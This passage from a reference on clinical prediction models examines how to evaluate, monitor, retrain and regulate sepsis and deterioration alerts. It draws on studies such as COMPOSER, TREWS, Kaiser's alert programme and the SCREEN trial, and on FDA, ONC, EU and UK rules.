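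A favourable appraisal can leave open the most important question, which is whether an alert could help anyone. The Northwell review used the original PROBAST and found no significant risk of bias in any of its three studies of the Epic sepsis model. It took the AUROC of 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues' work rather than the 0.47 from before treatment, which is more relevant to that question.

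## Measuring the effect on patients and monitoring the model in use

A silent run can show that a model flags septic patients whom the nurses missed, but not that flagging them helps. An alert saves a life only if staff respond by starting treatment sooner and the earlier treatment works. On the invented ward, the alert flagged 18 septic patients per 1,000 stays, but only about 4 of them would otherwise have been treated late. If earlier treatment lowered those patients' risk of death from 20% to 15%, the alert would prevent one death in every 5,000 stays. The number of deaths on a ward varies by much more than that from year to year for other reasons. Accuracy figures can't replace a count of deaths, because a model's discrimination can improve while more patients die, as happened at the hypothetical hospital that withheld treatment.

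### Before and after the launch

The easiest evaluation compares patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert. Its main weakness is that death rates also change for other reasons. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients at four British NHS trusts (groups of public hospitals) between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after a trust introduced a sepsis screening tool. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant at only two of the three trusts that had introduced one. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, describes a deterioration alert that also looked beneficial in a before-and-after comparison. When the researchers added a control group, the estimate became so imprecise that it was compatible with no effect.

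Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, evaluated COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts emergency nurses to possible sepsis. They compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before its launch at two emergency departments in San Diego with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. The published reduction is 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) because the researchers compared the 9.5% with the 11.4% that their statistical model predicted without the alert. The model allowed for season, trends and how ill the patients were. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the forecast that mortality would have risen without the alert. The reduction was also significant at only one of the two sites,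 and neither had a comparison group without the alert during the same months.

Another difficulty is that the study defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, so an alert that prompts doctors to order a culture and antibiotics can add patients to the group counted as septic. If these extra patients are only mildly ill, the group's death rate falls even if nobody lives longer. The two departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If all of the extra patients, about 110, would have survived anyway, the death rate among the others would be 10.5%, slightly higher than before the launch. This is an extreme assumption, since more people may fall ill in winter, and organ function and lactate at the onset of sepsis were similar in both periods. But a hospital can avoid the problem by counting deaths among everyone who came to the department, because an alert cannot change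 who belongs to that group.

### Patients whose alarm someone answered

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) review the study in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

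The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this work as a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. All the patients in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison cannot show how they would have fared without one. It can also make a useless alert look effective if doctors respond fastest to patients whose infection is obvious and those patients are also easier to treat.

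| | Risk of death | Confirmed within 3 hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with obvious signs | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| 100 patients with confusing signs | 20% | 30 | 70 |
| Deaths | | 14 of 110 (12.7%) | 16 of 90 (17.8%) |

Mortality is 5 points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed quickly, even though the alert had no effect. The bias can also make a useful alert appear harmful if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Adjustment helps only if the record contains the reasons for the quick response. Taj and colleagues rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias because a prompt response may depend on how the illness is developing, how clear the diagnosis is and how many staff are on duty.

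In the COMPOSER study, patients received antibiotics 6.7 hours sooner when nurses recorded that they would notify a doctor immediately than when nurses recorded that they suspected no infection. Boussina and colleagues suggest this as a plausible way the alert saved lives. However, antibiotics also came 5.9 hours sooner when nurses recorded that tests or treatment for sepsis were already under way, and in those cases the alert can't have changed much. Most of the 6.7-hour difference probably reflects which patients the nurses recognised as septic.

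### Staggered introduction

If hospitals introduce an alert at different times, those still waiting for it can serve as a comparison. Evaluators are then less likely to mistake a trend that affects all the hospitals for an effect of the alert.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated an alert system that the health system Kaiser Permanente introduced at 19 hospitals in California between August 2016 and January 2019. Every hour, software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. When the risk reached 8%, a nurse working remotely reviewed the record and, if necessary, called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the doctor. Ward staff did not see the scores, which spared them most of the false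 alarms. At this threshold, the system produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations.

The study included 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold while the programme was running, and 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the programme started at that hospital. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the second. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90), equivalent to 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible stays. The paper's estimate of 520 deaths avoided a year seems to come from applying this rate to all admissions, including people who went straight to intensive care. Applying it only to the roughly 153,000 eligible stays a year would give about 460 deaths avoided.

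Patients who never reached the threshold provide a check, because the alert should have had little effect on them. Their mortality hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which makes it less likely that a general improvement in care explains the result. But they were less likely to go to intensive care (relative risk 0.94), a reduction not much smaller than that among flagged patients (0.91). Something other than the alert may therefore have caused some of the fall in intensive care admissions.

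Only the first three hospitals started in random order, while practical considerations determined the order for the other 16. Escobar and colleagues also found no consistent change in treatment that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. Their analysis counted patients with incomplete follow-up as having done well, which could slightly favour the alert because every hospital was using it by the last month of the study.

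In SCREEN, a trial that Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, all the wards began showing sepsis alerts in random order. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software ran on 45 wards but initially hid its alerts, and another five wards began to show them every two months, a design called a stepped wedge. The alert was a simple rule rather than a learned model. It triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

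The trial took place in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021, and its analysis covered 60,055 patients. According to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment, however, the relative risk of death was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), a 15% reduction.

Both results can be correct. Suppose 3% of patients die on each of two wards in spring. In autumn, a pandemic raises the rate to 4% on the ward that still hides its alerts and to 3.4% on the ward that now shows them. The average for the three ward-seasons with hidden alerts is 3.3%, about the same as the 3.4% with visible alerts. Comparing the two wards in autumn instead gives a ratio of 0.85 (3.4 / 4.0). In SCREEN, 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% on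 the others. Some adjustment was therefore necessary, but the finding of a benefit depends on that adjustment being right.

A relative risk of 0.85 implies that the alerts prevented about 165 deaths, more than the extra treatment is likely to explain. Among the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert, about 370 more started new antibiotics and about 330 more received intravenous fluids within 12 hours than would be expected from the rates among patients who triggered a hidden alert. The alerts may also have led staff to watch patients more closely or treat them sooner, or the adjusted estimate may overstate the benefit.

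The trial also found signs of harm. With visible alerts, patients had 20% higher adjusted odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, 24% higher odds of an emergency call for a cardiac arrest, and 30% higher odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can cause. However, they had fewer infections with drug-resistant bacteria and less need for drugs that raise blood pressure. The pandemic may explain some of the harm, but anyone who trusts the adjustment enough to accept the lower mortality should take these results seriously too.

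### What randomising patients has shown

Randomising individual patients avoids the problem of changes over time, because patients with and without the alert are in hospital during the same weeks. In one American trial that Taj and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, an emergency department randomised 598 patients with sepsis. For 285 of them, clinicians saw a warning from Epic's sepsis model and a pharmacist received an automatic message. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The trial was published in 2022, so the model was almost certainly version 1, which had performed poorly at Michigan. A weak model may still help if its alert reaches someone who can act on it. We cannot tell from the trial how much the pharmacist's message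 contributed, and it took place in a single hospital.

A Thai trial randomised emergency department shifts to a machine learning alert or a conventional rule-based one. Among 574 septic patients, 68.4% of those under the machine learning alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% under the rule. The median time to antibiotics was only slightly shorter, at 46 minutes rather than 50, so replacing an existing rule with a learned model may not gain much.

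The evidence on deaths is more mixed. In a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 patients, software read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Mortality after 90 days was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without them, and most of the benefit was in patients the software rated high-risk. A second Taiwanese trial, published in 2025, tested an alert for weak heart function in 13,631 patients. Doctors diagnosed more cases with the alert, but 30-day mortality was similar, at 4.3% with it and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). Taj and colleagues rated this second trial at high risk of bias because the researchers had changed the main outcome and updated the trial's registration after they finished collecting data.

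Escobar and colleagues discuss an earlier randomised trial, which found that deterioration alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or intensive care admissions. The scoping review also includes a randomised sepsis trial by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on the outcomes it measured.

Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2026 and found only nine that included a comparison and in which clinicians used a learned model in practice to treat adult medical patients. Care usually became faster or more complete. Four studies reported lower mortality, but three of these, of TREWS, COMPOSER and the Kaiser alert, were not randomised. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of all kinds of sepsis alert and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91), close to the Kaiser and SCREEN results. An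 effect of this size would be very valuable, but the estimate may be too optimistic because pooling studies does not remove biases that they share.

Trials that randomise patients have a weakness of their own. A nurse who sees alerts for some patients may become more watchful with the rest, which hides part of the benefit. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. In a simple trial that assigns each ward once, the number needed grows by a factor of:

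1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation within wards

With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same ward, the trial needs about twice as many patients as one that randomizes patients individually. Even without this effect, a trial that measures deaths must be large because deaths are rare. SCREEN's planned sample was 65,250 patients, to detect a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. Most hospitals could not run a trial that large alone, but they could join a shared trial or measure a more common outcome, such as late treatment.

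### Withholding some alarms

Once an alert is running everywhere, a hospital no longer has a comparison group of patients treated without it. The hospital can create one by withholding a random share of the alerts. The software still records when it would have raised them, as in a silent run.

Suppose a hospital with 20,000 stays a year has 40 alerts per 1,000 stays, or 800 in total, and withholds one in ten. If 32% of the 80 patients whose alerts were withheld turn out to have sepsis, the true PPV is probably between 22% and 43%. This is precise enough to detect a large change in the model's performance, but 80 patients are far too few to show an effect on deaths.

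The ethical objection is that the hospital deliberately hides the software's warning that a patient may be dangerously ill. In the example, about 26 of the 80 patients would have sepsis. If their care resembled that at Michigan, where most flagged patients received timely antibiotics anyway, about six of them would be treated late. Some of those six might come to harm that an alarm would have prevented.

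The usual reply is that nobody yet knows whether the alarm does more good than harm. SCREEN's results on kidney treatment and infection show that this uncertainty is real. Patients without an alarm still get ordinary care, the same as patients before the launch and at hospitals without the software. A hospital that never makes the comparison could also expose thousands of people to a useless or harmful alert.

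This reply becomes weaker as evidence of benefit accumulates. It also assumes that ordinary care has not deteriorated, although nurses may have come to rely on the alarms. A hospital can reduce the risk by always showing alarms for the highest scores and withholding them only near the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful. It should obtain ethical approval, let staff act on their own concerns as usual, and decide beforehand which results would end the comparison. Escobar and colleagues lacked both the technical means and the organisation's approval to randomise patients, so a hospital that wants to randomise should plan for it when it buys the software.

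Two alternatives avoid withholding alarms from patients who qualify for them. A hospital group can introduce each new version at a few sites at a time, in random order. Researchers can also compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as ill but trigger no alarm. The scoping review describes a study that used this second method and estimated that a deterioration alert reduced the number of patients near its threshold who needed an escalation of care. The study's result applies only to patients with borderline scores.

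### What to track

Monitoring should cover each step from the input data to the patient's outcome, because a fault in the inputs can show up within hours, whereas a change in deaths may take years to detect. The schedule below would suit the invented sepsis alert, though other schedules could also work.

| | What to measure | How often | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing values, typical value and units of each input | Daily, automatically | The missing share doubles, or the typical value jumps |
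| Scores | Number of alerts, and patients without a score | Daily, with a weekly review | The number is outside its expected range |
| Actions | Alerts answered within 30 minutes, orders that follow, overrides | Weekly | Staff answer fewer alerts than the launch plan assumed |
| Outcomes | PPV from chart review, missed cases, late treatment | Monthly | The result clearly differs from the silent run |
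| Benefit and harm | Deaths among all ward patients, antibiotic use, *C. difficile* infections | Every three months | The trend is worse than on comparable wards |

The expected range should allow for chance. If a ward has 400 stays a week and averages 40 alerts per 1,000 stays, it should expect 16 alerts a week. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, here 4, so a week with fewer than 4 or more than 28 alerts would be very unusual. Limits set much closer to 16 would flag weeks that differ from the average only by chance.

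The hospital should calculate these measures separately by age, sex, race, language, department and completeness of the record. Outcomes in a small group may take a year or more to accumulate, but missing inputs, alert rates and response times are available much sooner. If staff answer 85% of alerts overall but 60% of alerts for patients who need an interpreter, the hospital can act without waiting for mortality data.

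*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model designed to label a case "indeterminate" when the data look too unfamiliar for a reliable prediction. These labels can help with monitoring, because a sudden rise in indeterminate cases suggests that the patients or the data have changed.

### Why performance changes

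A model's performance can change because the hospital has different patients, because staff record the same patients differently, or because the model has changed patients' care. Statisticians often call such changes drift. The right response to one cause can be harmful when the actual cause is another.

The withheld alarms help to distinguish them. Suppose the PPV was 32% in the silent run.

| PPV when staff see the alarm | PPV when it is withheld | Likely explanation |
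|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Patients or recording practices have changed |
| 20% | 32% | Staff are preventing some cases |
| 45% | 32% | Alarms are prompting diagnoses that nobody would otherwise have recorded |

In the second row, the lower PPV is good news, and the hospital should not change the model. In the third row, staff may be finding real cases they used to miss or giving the diagnosis too freely, and someone has to read the patients' charts to find out which.

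In the first row, the hospital still has to distinguish a change in patients from a change in recording. A change in recording often begins on a particular day and affects one department or one input, such as when a laboratory starts reporting results in different units. A change in patients usually affects several inputs that different staff record. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by STAT in which a sepsis algorithm lost much of its predictive value as the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

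Even in a trial, the causes of a difference in alert rates can be hard to separate. In SCREEN, 14.6% of patients triggered an alert on wards that displayed alerts, compared with 17.6% on wards that hid them. The patients may have differed, or earlier care may have stopped some from getting worse. Nurses may also have recorded breathing rates and mental state differently when an abnormal entry could trigger an alert that required a response.

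### Retraining on data that the alarms have altered

Vendors and hospitals often retrain a model when its accuracy falls. If the accuracy fell because the alarms worked, retraining can undo the benefit.

Suppose 100 patients a year show a certain pattern of vital signs, and 40 of them would deteriorate if nobody responded. The model estimates their risk at 40% and raises an alarm for any risk above 18%. Nurses respond and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. If the hospital retrains the model on the first year's data, the model estimates the risk at 10% and stops raising alarms for these patients. The nurses stop responding, and 40 patients deteriorate the next year. Retraining on the second year's data brings the alarms back, and the cycle repeats.

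Keeping the old data only delays the problem. The table shows what happens if the hospital retrains every year on all the data so far.

| | Predicted risk | Alarm | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | – | No | 40 |
| Year 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| Year 2 | 25% | Yes | 10 |
| Year 3 | 20% | Yes | 10 |
| Year 4 | 17.5% | No | 40 |

The alarm works for three years and then goes silent because it worked.

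Retraining can also raise risk scores. If a sepsis alarm causes more mildly ill patients to be counted as septic, the next model will give similar patients higher scores.

A hospital that has withheld some alarms can correct for both effects. If it withheld one in ten at random, it can leave out the flagged patients whose alarms staff saw and count each flagged patient whose alarm was withheld ten times. In the example, alarms would be withheld for 10 patients a year, of whom about 4 would deteriorate, so the new estimate would still be about 40%. An estimate from so few patients is unreliable, so the hospital would need to combine data from several years or several sites. If it has withheld no alarms, it can keep the patients from before the launch as its main training data, as long as the patients and their treatment have not changed much since. Recording each alarm and the response to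 it is also useful, but adjusting for the response has the same problem as the TREWS comparison, because staff choose whom to treat first.

### When to recalibrate, pause or withdraw

The hospital should agree on its responses before the launch, and name someone with the authority to carry them out at night.

Recalibration is appropriate when the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, including in patients whose alarms staff did not see. If its ranking has also worsened, the hospital needs to retrain or replace the model. In either case, the hospital should treat the result as a new model and repeat the tests, starting with past records and a short silent run.

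A hospital should be able to pause a score quickly and with little proof. It might do so because of a broken data feed, an implausible number of alerts, an untested software update or a serious incident in which the score may have misled staff. NHS Blood and Transplant did something similar when it removed an untested change to the liver ranking after eight days. During a pause, the software can keep calculating scores without showing them, so that the hospital can find the fault. The hospital must tell staff that the alarms are off, because they may otherwise take the absence of alarms as a sign that patients are well.

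Withdrawing a model makes sense when its benefit is too small to justify the work or harm it causes and a reasonable attempt to repair it has failed. If staff answer few alerts, the hospital should first find out why. Escobar and colleagues report that when Duke University researchers tested an automated early warning score, nurses largely ignored it, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at another health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Ignored alerts still interrupt staff, and managers may wrongly believe that the alerts protect patients.

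If an alert does not help patients, changing how it reaches staff may be enough to fix it. Kaiser's two pilot hospitals displayed scores to clinicians every six hours, but Kaiser replaced this with hourly monitoring by remote nurses before expanding the programme. If such changes do not help, the hospital should remove the alert, even if its AUROC is good.

Hospitals can easily leave a poor model running because keeping it requires no decision. Many organisations were still using the first Epic sepsis model four years after the Michigan study. If approval expired after a year, a model would be switched off unless its owner renewed the approval. To do so, the owner would have to show how many patients the model flagged that staff would have missed, what staff did for them, and whether patients on comparable wards without the alert did worse.

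## Dividing responsibility among vendors, hospitals and regulators

To renew a model's approval each year, someone has to know what the model predicts, have its past scores and be able to read patients' charts. Usually no single organisation meets all three requirements. The vendor chose the target and has the training data. The hospital has the orders, outcomes and charts, and decides what staff do about a high score. A regulator starts with none of this information but can require both sides to test and disclose.

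The vendor is therefore best placed to find a wrong target or an input that reveals a doctor's suspicion, and the hospital to find a threshold that triggers more alerts than its staff can handle. Responsibility for thin records and hidden treatment effects is harder to assign. The vendor knows how the model handles a blank field, but only the hospital can find out why it is blank.

### How many hospitals test their models

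Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her co-authors published the best-known figures on hospitals' testing of predictive models in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong stressed that testing for bias lags well behind the use of the models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals using models from their record vendor, which they know less about.

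*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the next round of the same survey. The last three columns show how many of the hospitals that use predictive models tested or monitored all or most of their models.

| US hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
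|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small, usually rural) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Testing became more common overall, but the gap between hospitals grew. The share of hospitals that tested for accuracy was 22 percentage points higher among those in a system than among independent ones in 2023, and 35 points higher in 2024. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that hospitals with high operating margins also test more, and that the researchers warned of a "growing digital divide".

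Including hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models raises the figures to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. For accuracy, 15% of respondents did not know and about 3% said none of their models had been tested. For bias, the shares were 21% and about 5%. The respondent was typically the chief information officer. About half of hospitals responded, and those that test their models may have been more willing to take part.

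The survey's examples of testing were also narrow: sensitivity and specificity for accuracy, and equal false positive rates across groups for bias. A hospital could have run both checks on the care management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, using recorded costs as the outcome, without learning that the score predicted the wrong thing. No survey has measured how many hospitals have looked for a specification failure, but the share is probably much smaller than 71%.

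### When software counts as a medical device

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

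Under FDA guidance, a sepsis alarm counts as a medical device because it supports an urgent decision. The FDA also lists as devices software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration, and software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure. But the guidance is not binding, and many hospitals use sepsis and deterioration scores that came with their record systems.

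The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Its commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that much of the earlier policy remains. Under one change, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

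In the examples, whether the FDA enforces its rules now depends largely on how far ahead the software predicts. The FDA will not enforce them for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from a few standard facts, but it will if the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It will not enforce them for a tool that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning, but it will for one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital. Urgency is a sensible reason for closer oversight, because a hurried clinician cannot check the software's reasoning. But the faults in the UK's liver ranking were in a long-range forecast, and even a clinician with plenty of time would have struggled to see them in one patient's score.

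A cost-based score that selects patients for an extra-care programme would probably not need device review, because it does not diagnose or treat them. When a score does go through review, the FDA looks at whether the evidence supports the intended use. A reviewer might well object if a vendor claimed to detect sepsis but had tested the model against billing codes. However, the FDA's guidance covers which software needs review and does not describe how to test a score's target.

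The FDA recommends that developers who want the exemption tell clinicians when an expected input is missing. A warning would help when a blood test is absent, but not for the invented patient Bea, whose record would look complete even though nobody had entered her diabetes.

### A disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems in the US. Hospitals need a certified system to avoid Medicare payment cuts, so ONC's rules apply to nearly every large vendor. From the start of 2025, vendors had to describe each predictive model they supplied with a certified system, in what became known as a model card.

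ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists 31 items for the card, including the value the model produces, its intended use, who was in the training data and how the vendor monitors it. Vendors could mark 11 of the items as unavailable, including all those on external testing, the model's validity on local data and its effect on patients. A card could therefore meet the rule without giving the information a hospital most needed.

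The rule was still useful for finding a wrong target. A card for the care management score would have had to say that the output was predicted cost, which a buyer could have compared with the intended use. Nobody would have had to train the model on another target or compare who was selected. The card described the people in the training data but not how the model performed for patients with thin records. It also had no item for the treatment that past patients had received.

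ONC has now repealed these duties. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). It removes the card and a separate duty to analyse and reduce each model's risks. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

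Quite possibly, few clinicians read the cards, although ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged them to ask vendors to "show me the source attributes!" But the cards had been compulsory for only a year when ONC proposed to drop them, and they were better suited to the people who buy and test models than to doctors at the bedside. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

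### Discrimination law and accreditation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scoring rules as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The duty falls on the hospital or insurer that uses the tool and generally not on the vendor.

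The regulation's focus on inputs is poorly suited to specification failures. The care management score did not use race. A hospital would still have had to identify it because it used age and sex, but someone looking for discrimination by age or sex might never have compared illness across racial groups. The general ban on discrimination covers such a score whatever its inputs, but the regulation prescribes no test, so a hospital could plausibly argue that comparing predicted with actual costs was a reasonable effort. The law is not meant to address faults that harm all groups equally, such as an alarm that comes too late for everyone.

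In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on AI. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, ask vendors how they tested their tools, assess bias and monitor performance. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital could follow it without comparing targets or discarding scores that came after a doctor's orders. Hospitals already prepare for the Joint Commission's inspections, so if the Commission made even one of these tests a condition of accreditation, many more hospitals would run it.

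### European and British rules

EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs such decisions generally needs approval from an independent body. EU guidance expects makers to show a "valid clinical association" between the software's output and the relevant condition. This requirement comes closer than the American rules to testing a score's target, but a score that predicts cost might still pass, because sicker people cost more on average.

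The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need independent approval, such as most software devices. Developers will have to look for bias and gaps in the data, and examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A conscientious developer who did this would almost certainly notice that cost stands in for illness. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers will also have to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. This last duty covers part of the treatment problem but not the asthma pattern, because a fixed model can learn that pattern from old records.

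In Great Britain, the MHRA also regulates software with a medical purpose as a device. Under the current regulations, which derive from older EU law, much of this software is in the lowest risk class, so its maker can declare compliance without independent review. The MHRA has said it wants to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale. This monitoring could reveal a specification failure, but only after patients had been exposed to it.

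None of these American, European or British rules specifies a test for a wrong prediction target, sparse patient records or the effects of treatment. The table shows the closest duty in each.

| Rule | Wrong target | Thin record | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of devices | Evidence must fit the intended use | No specific test | No specific test |
| US model cards (until 28 December 2026) | Disclose the output and intended use | Describe the training population | None |
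| Section 1557 | Reasonable efforts, if a protected group is worse off | The same | The same |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary bias assessment | Voluntary bias assessment | None |
| EU device law | Show that the output is associated with the condition | Clinical evaluation, with no specific test | No specific test |
| EU AI Act (from 2027 and 2028) | Examine what the data represent | Look for gaps and bias | Limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
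| British device law | Often the maker's own assessment | Often the maker's own assessment | No specific test |

### Two sepsis scores

The FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024, making it the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to receive FDA authorisation. The score combines 22 measurements, including two blood markers of infection and inflammation, to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Epic's sepsis models came to hospitals as part of its record system, without FDA authorisation.

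| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Epic's sepsis model, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | Those with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Patients in general, suspected or not |
| Target | Sepsis-3 | Sepsis-3 |
| AUROC in outside testing | 0.81 in 698 patients | 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 encounters |
| Who tested it | The company and partner hospitals, before authorisation | Independent researchers, years after release |

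The AUROCs are not comparable because everyone in the ImmunoScore study was ill enough for a doctor to suspect an infection, which makes the septic patients harder to pick out. Epic's model also scored lower at Mass General Brigham when the researchers looked only at patients admitted from the emergency department.

The more useful difference is that Prenosis states its score is for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Every such patient has a blood culture order, so the order cannot leak into the prediction unnoticed. Hospitals also know from the start that the score will not find patients whom nobody suspects. They learned this about Epic's first model only from outside researchers.

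Although the ImmunoScore is authorised, its target is still Sepsis-3, which depends on what doctors do, and its validation study did not show that using the score saves lives. With 698 patients, the study provided little evidence about small groups. A hospital that chose between these two products only by their regulatory status would give up the evidence from much larger independent studies and would still have to run its own tests.

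### What each side can reasonably refuse

Vendors argue that they cannot guarantee how a model performs in a hospital they do not control. The hospital chooses the threshold, the patients and the response, and may train the model on its own data. Vendors can therefore fairly reject blame for a threshold that produces too many alerts, but not for a wrong target, which is the same in every hospital. If checking version 2 of Epic's model for leakage took an analyst 80 hours, the 731 hospitals using it in August 2025 would together spend about 58,000 hours repeating the same work. Epic could instead do the check at a few sites and publish the results.

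Vendors also want to protect trade secrets. A published formula would help competitors, and some of the weights may have taken years of work. But most of the tests in this reference require only the scores, their timestamps and a plain statement of the target. The federal court in the nH Predict lawsuit made a similar distinction when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how the tool works but not its source code.

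ONC estimated in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) that its proposals would save developers an average of 4,000 hours each in the first year, or about two full-time jobs, which would matter to a small company. But the estimate covers the whole proposal, which would have removed 34 certification criteria, and ONC eventually removed only 14. The health department's estimate of more than $1.5 billion in savings, reported in Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), also covers the whole rule. Neither estimate isolates the cost of model cards, and some of the work saved will shift to hospitals that have to find out the same facts themselves.

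Hospitals reply that they cannot test scores without access to them, and that many have no staff to do the testing. The survey supports the claim about staff, at least for independent hospitals. Lack of access is a weaker excuse when a hospital never asked for the scores before signing the contract. No vendor can discover from outside the hospital that nurses have stopped answering alerts, or that a clinic now uses a score meant for appointment reminders to decide when to overbook.

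In a workable division, the vendor would test the target, the timing and the treatment assumptions before sale, and publish the results. The hospital would test its own records, threshold and staff response, with help from a larger partner if it is small. Regulators would check that both had done so. At present, American hospitals have to use contracts to get vendors to do most of their part of the testing and publication.

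### What to demand in a contract

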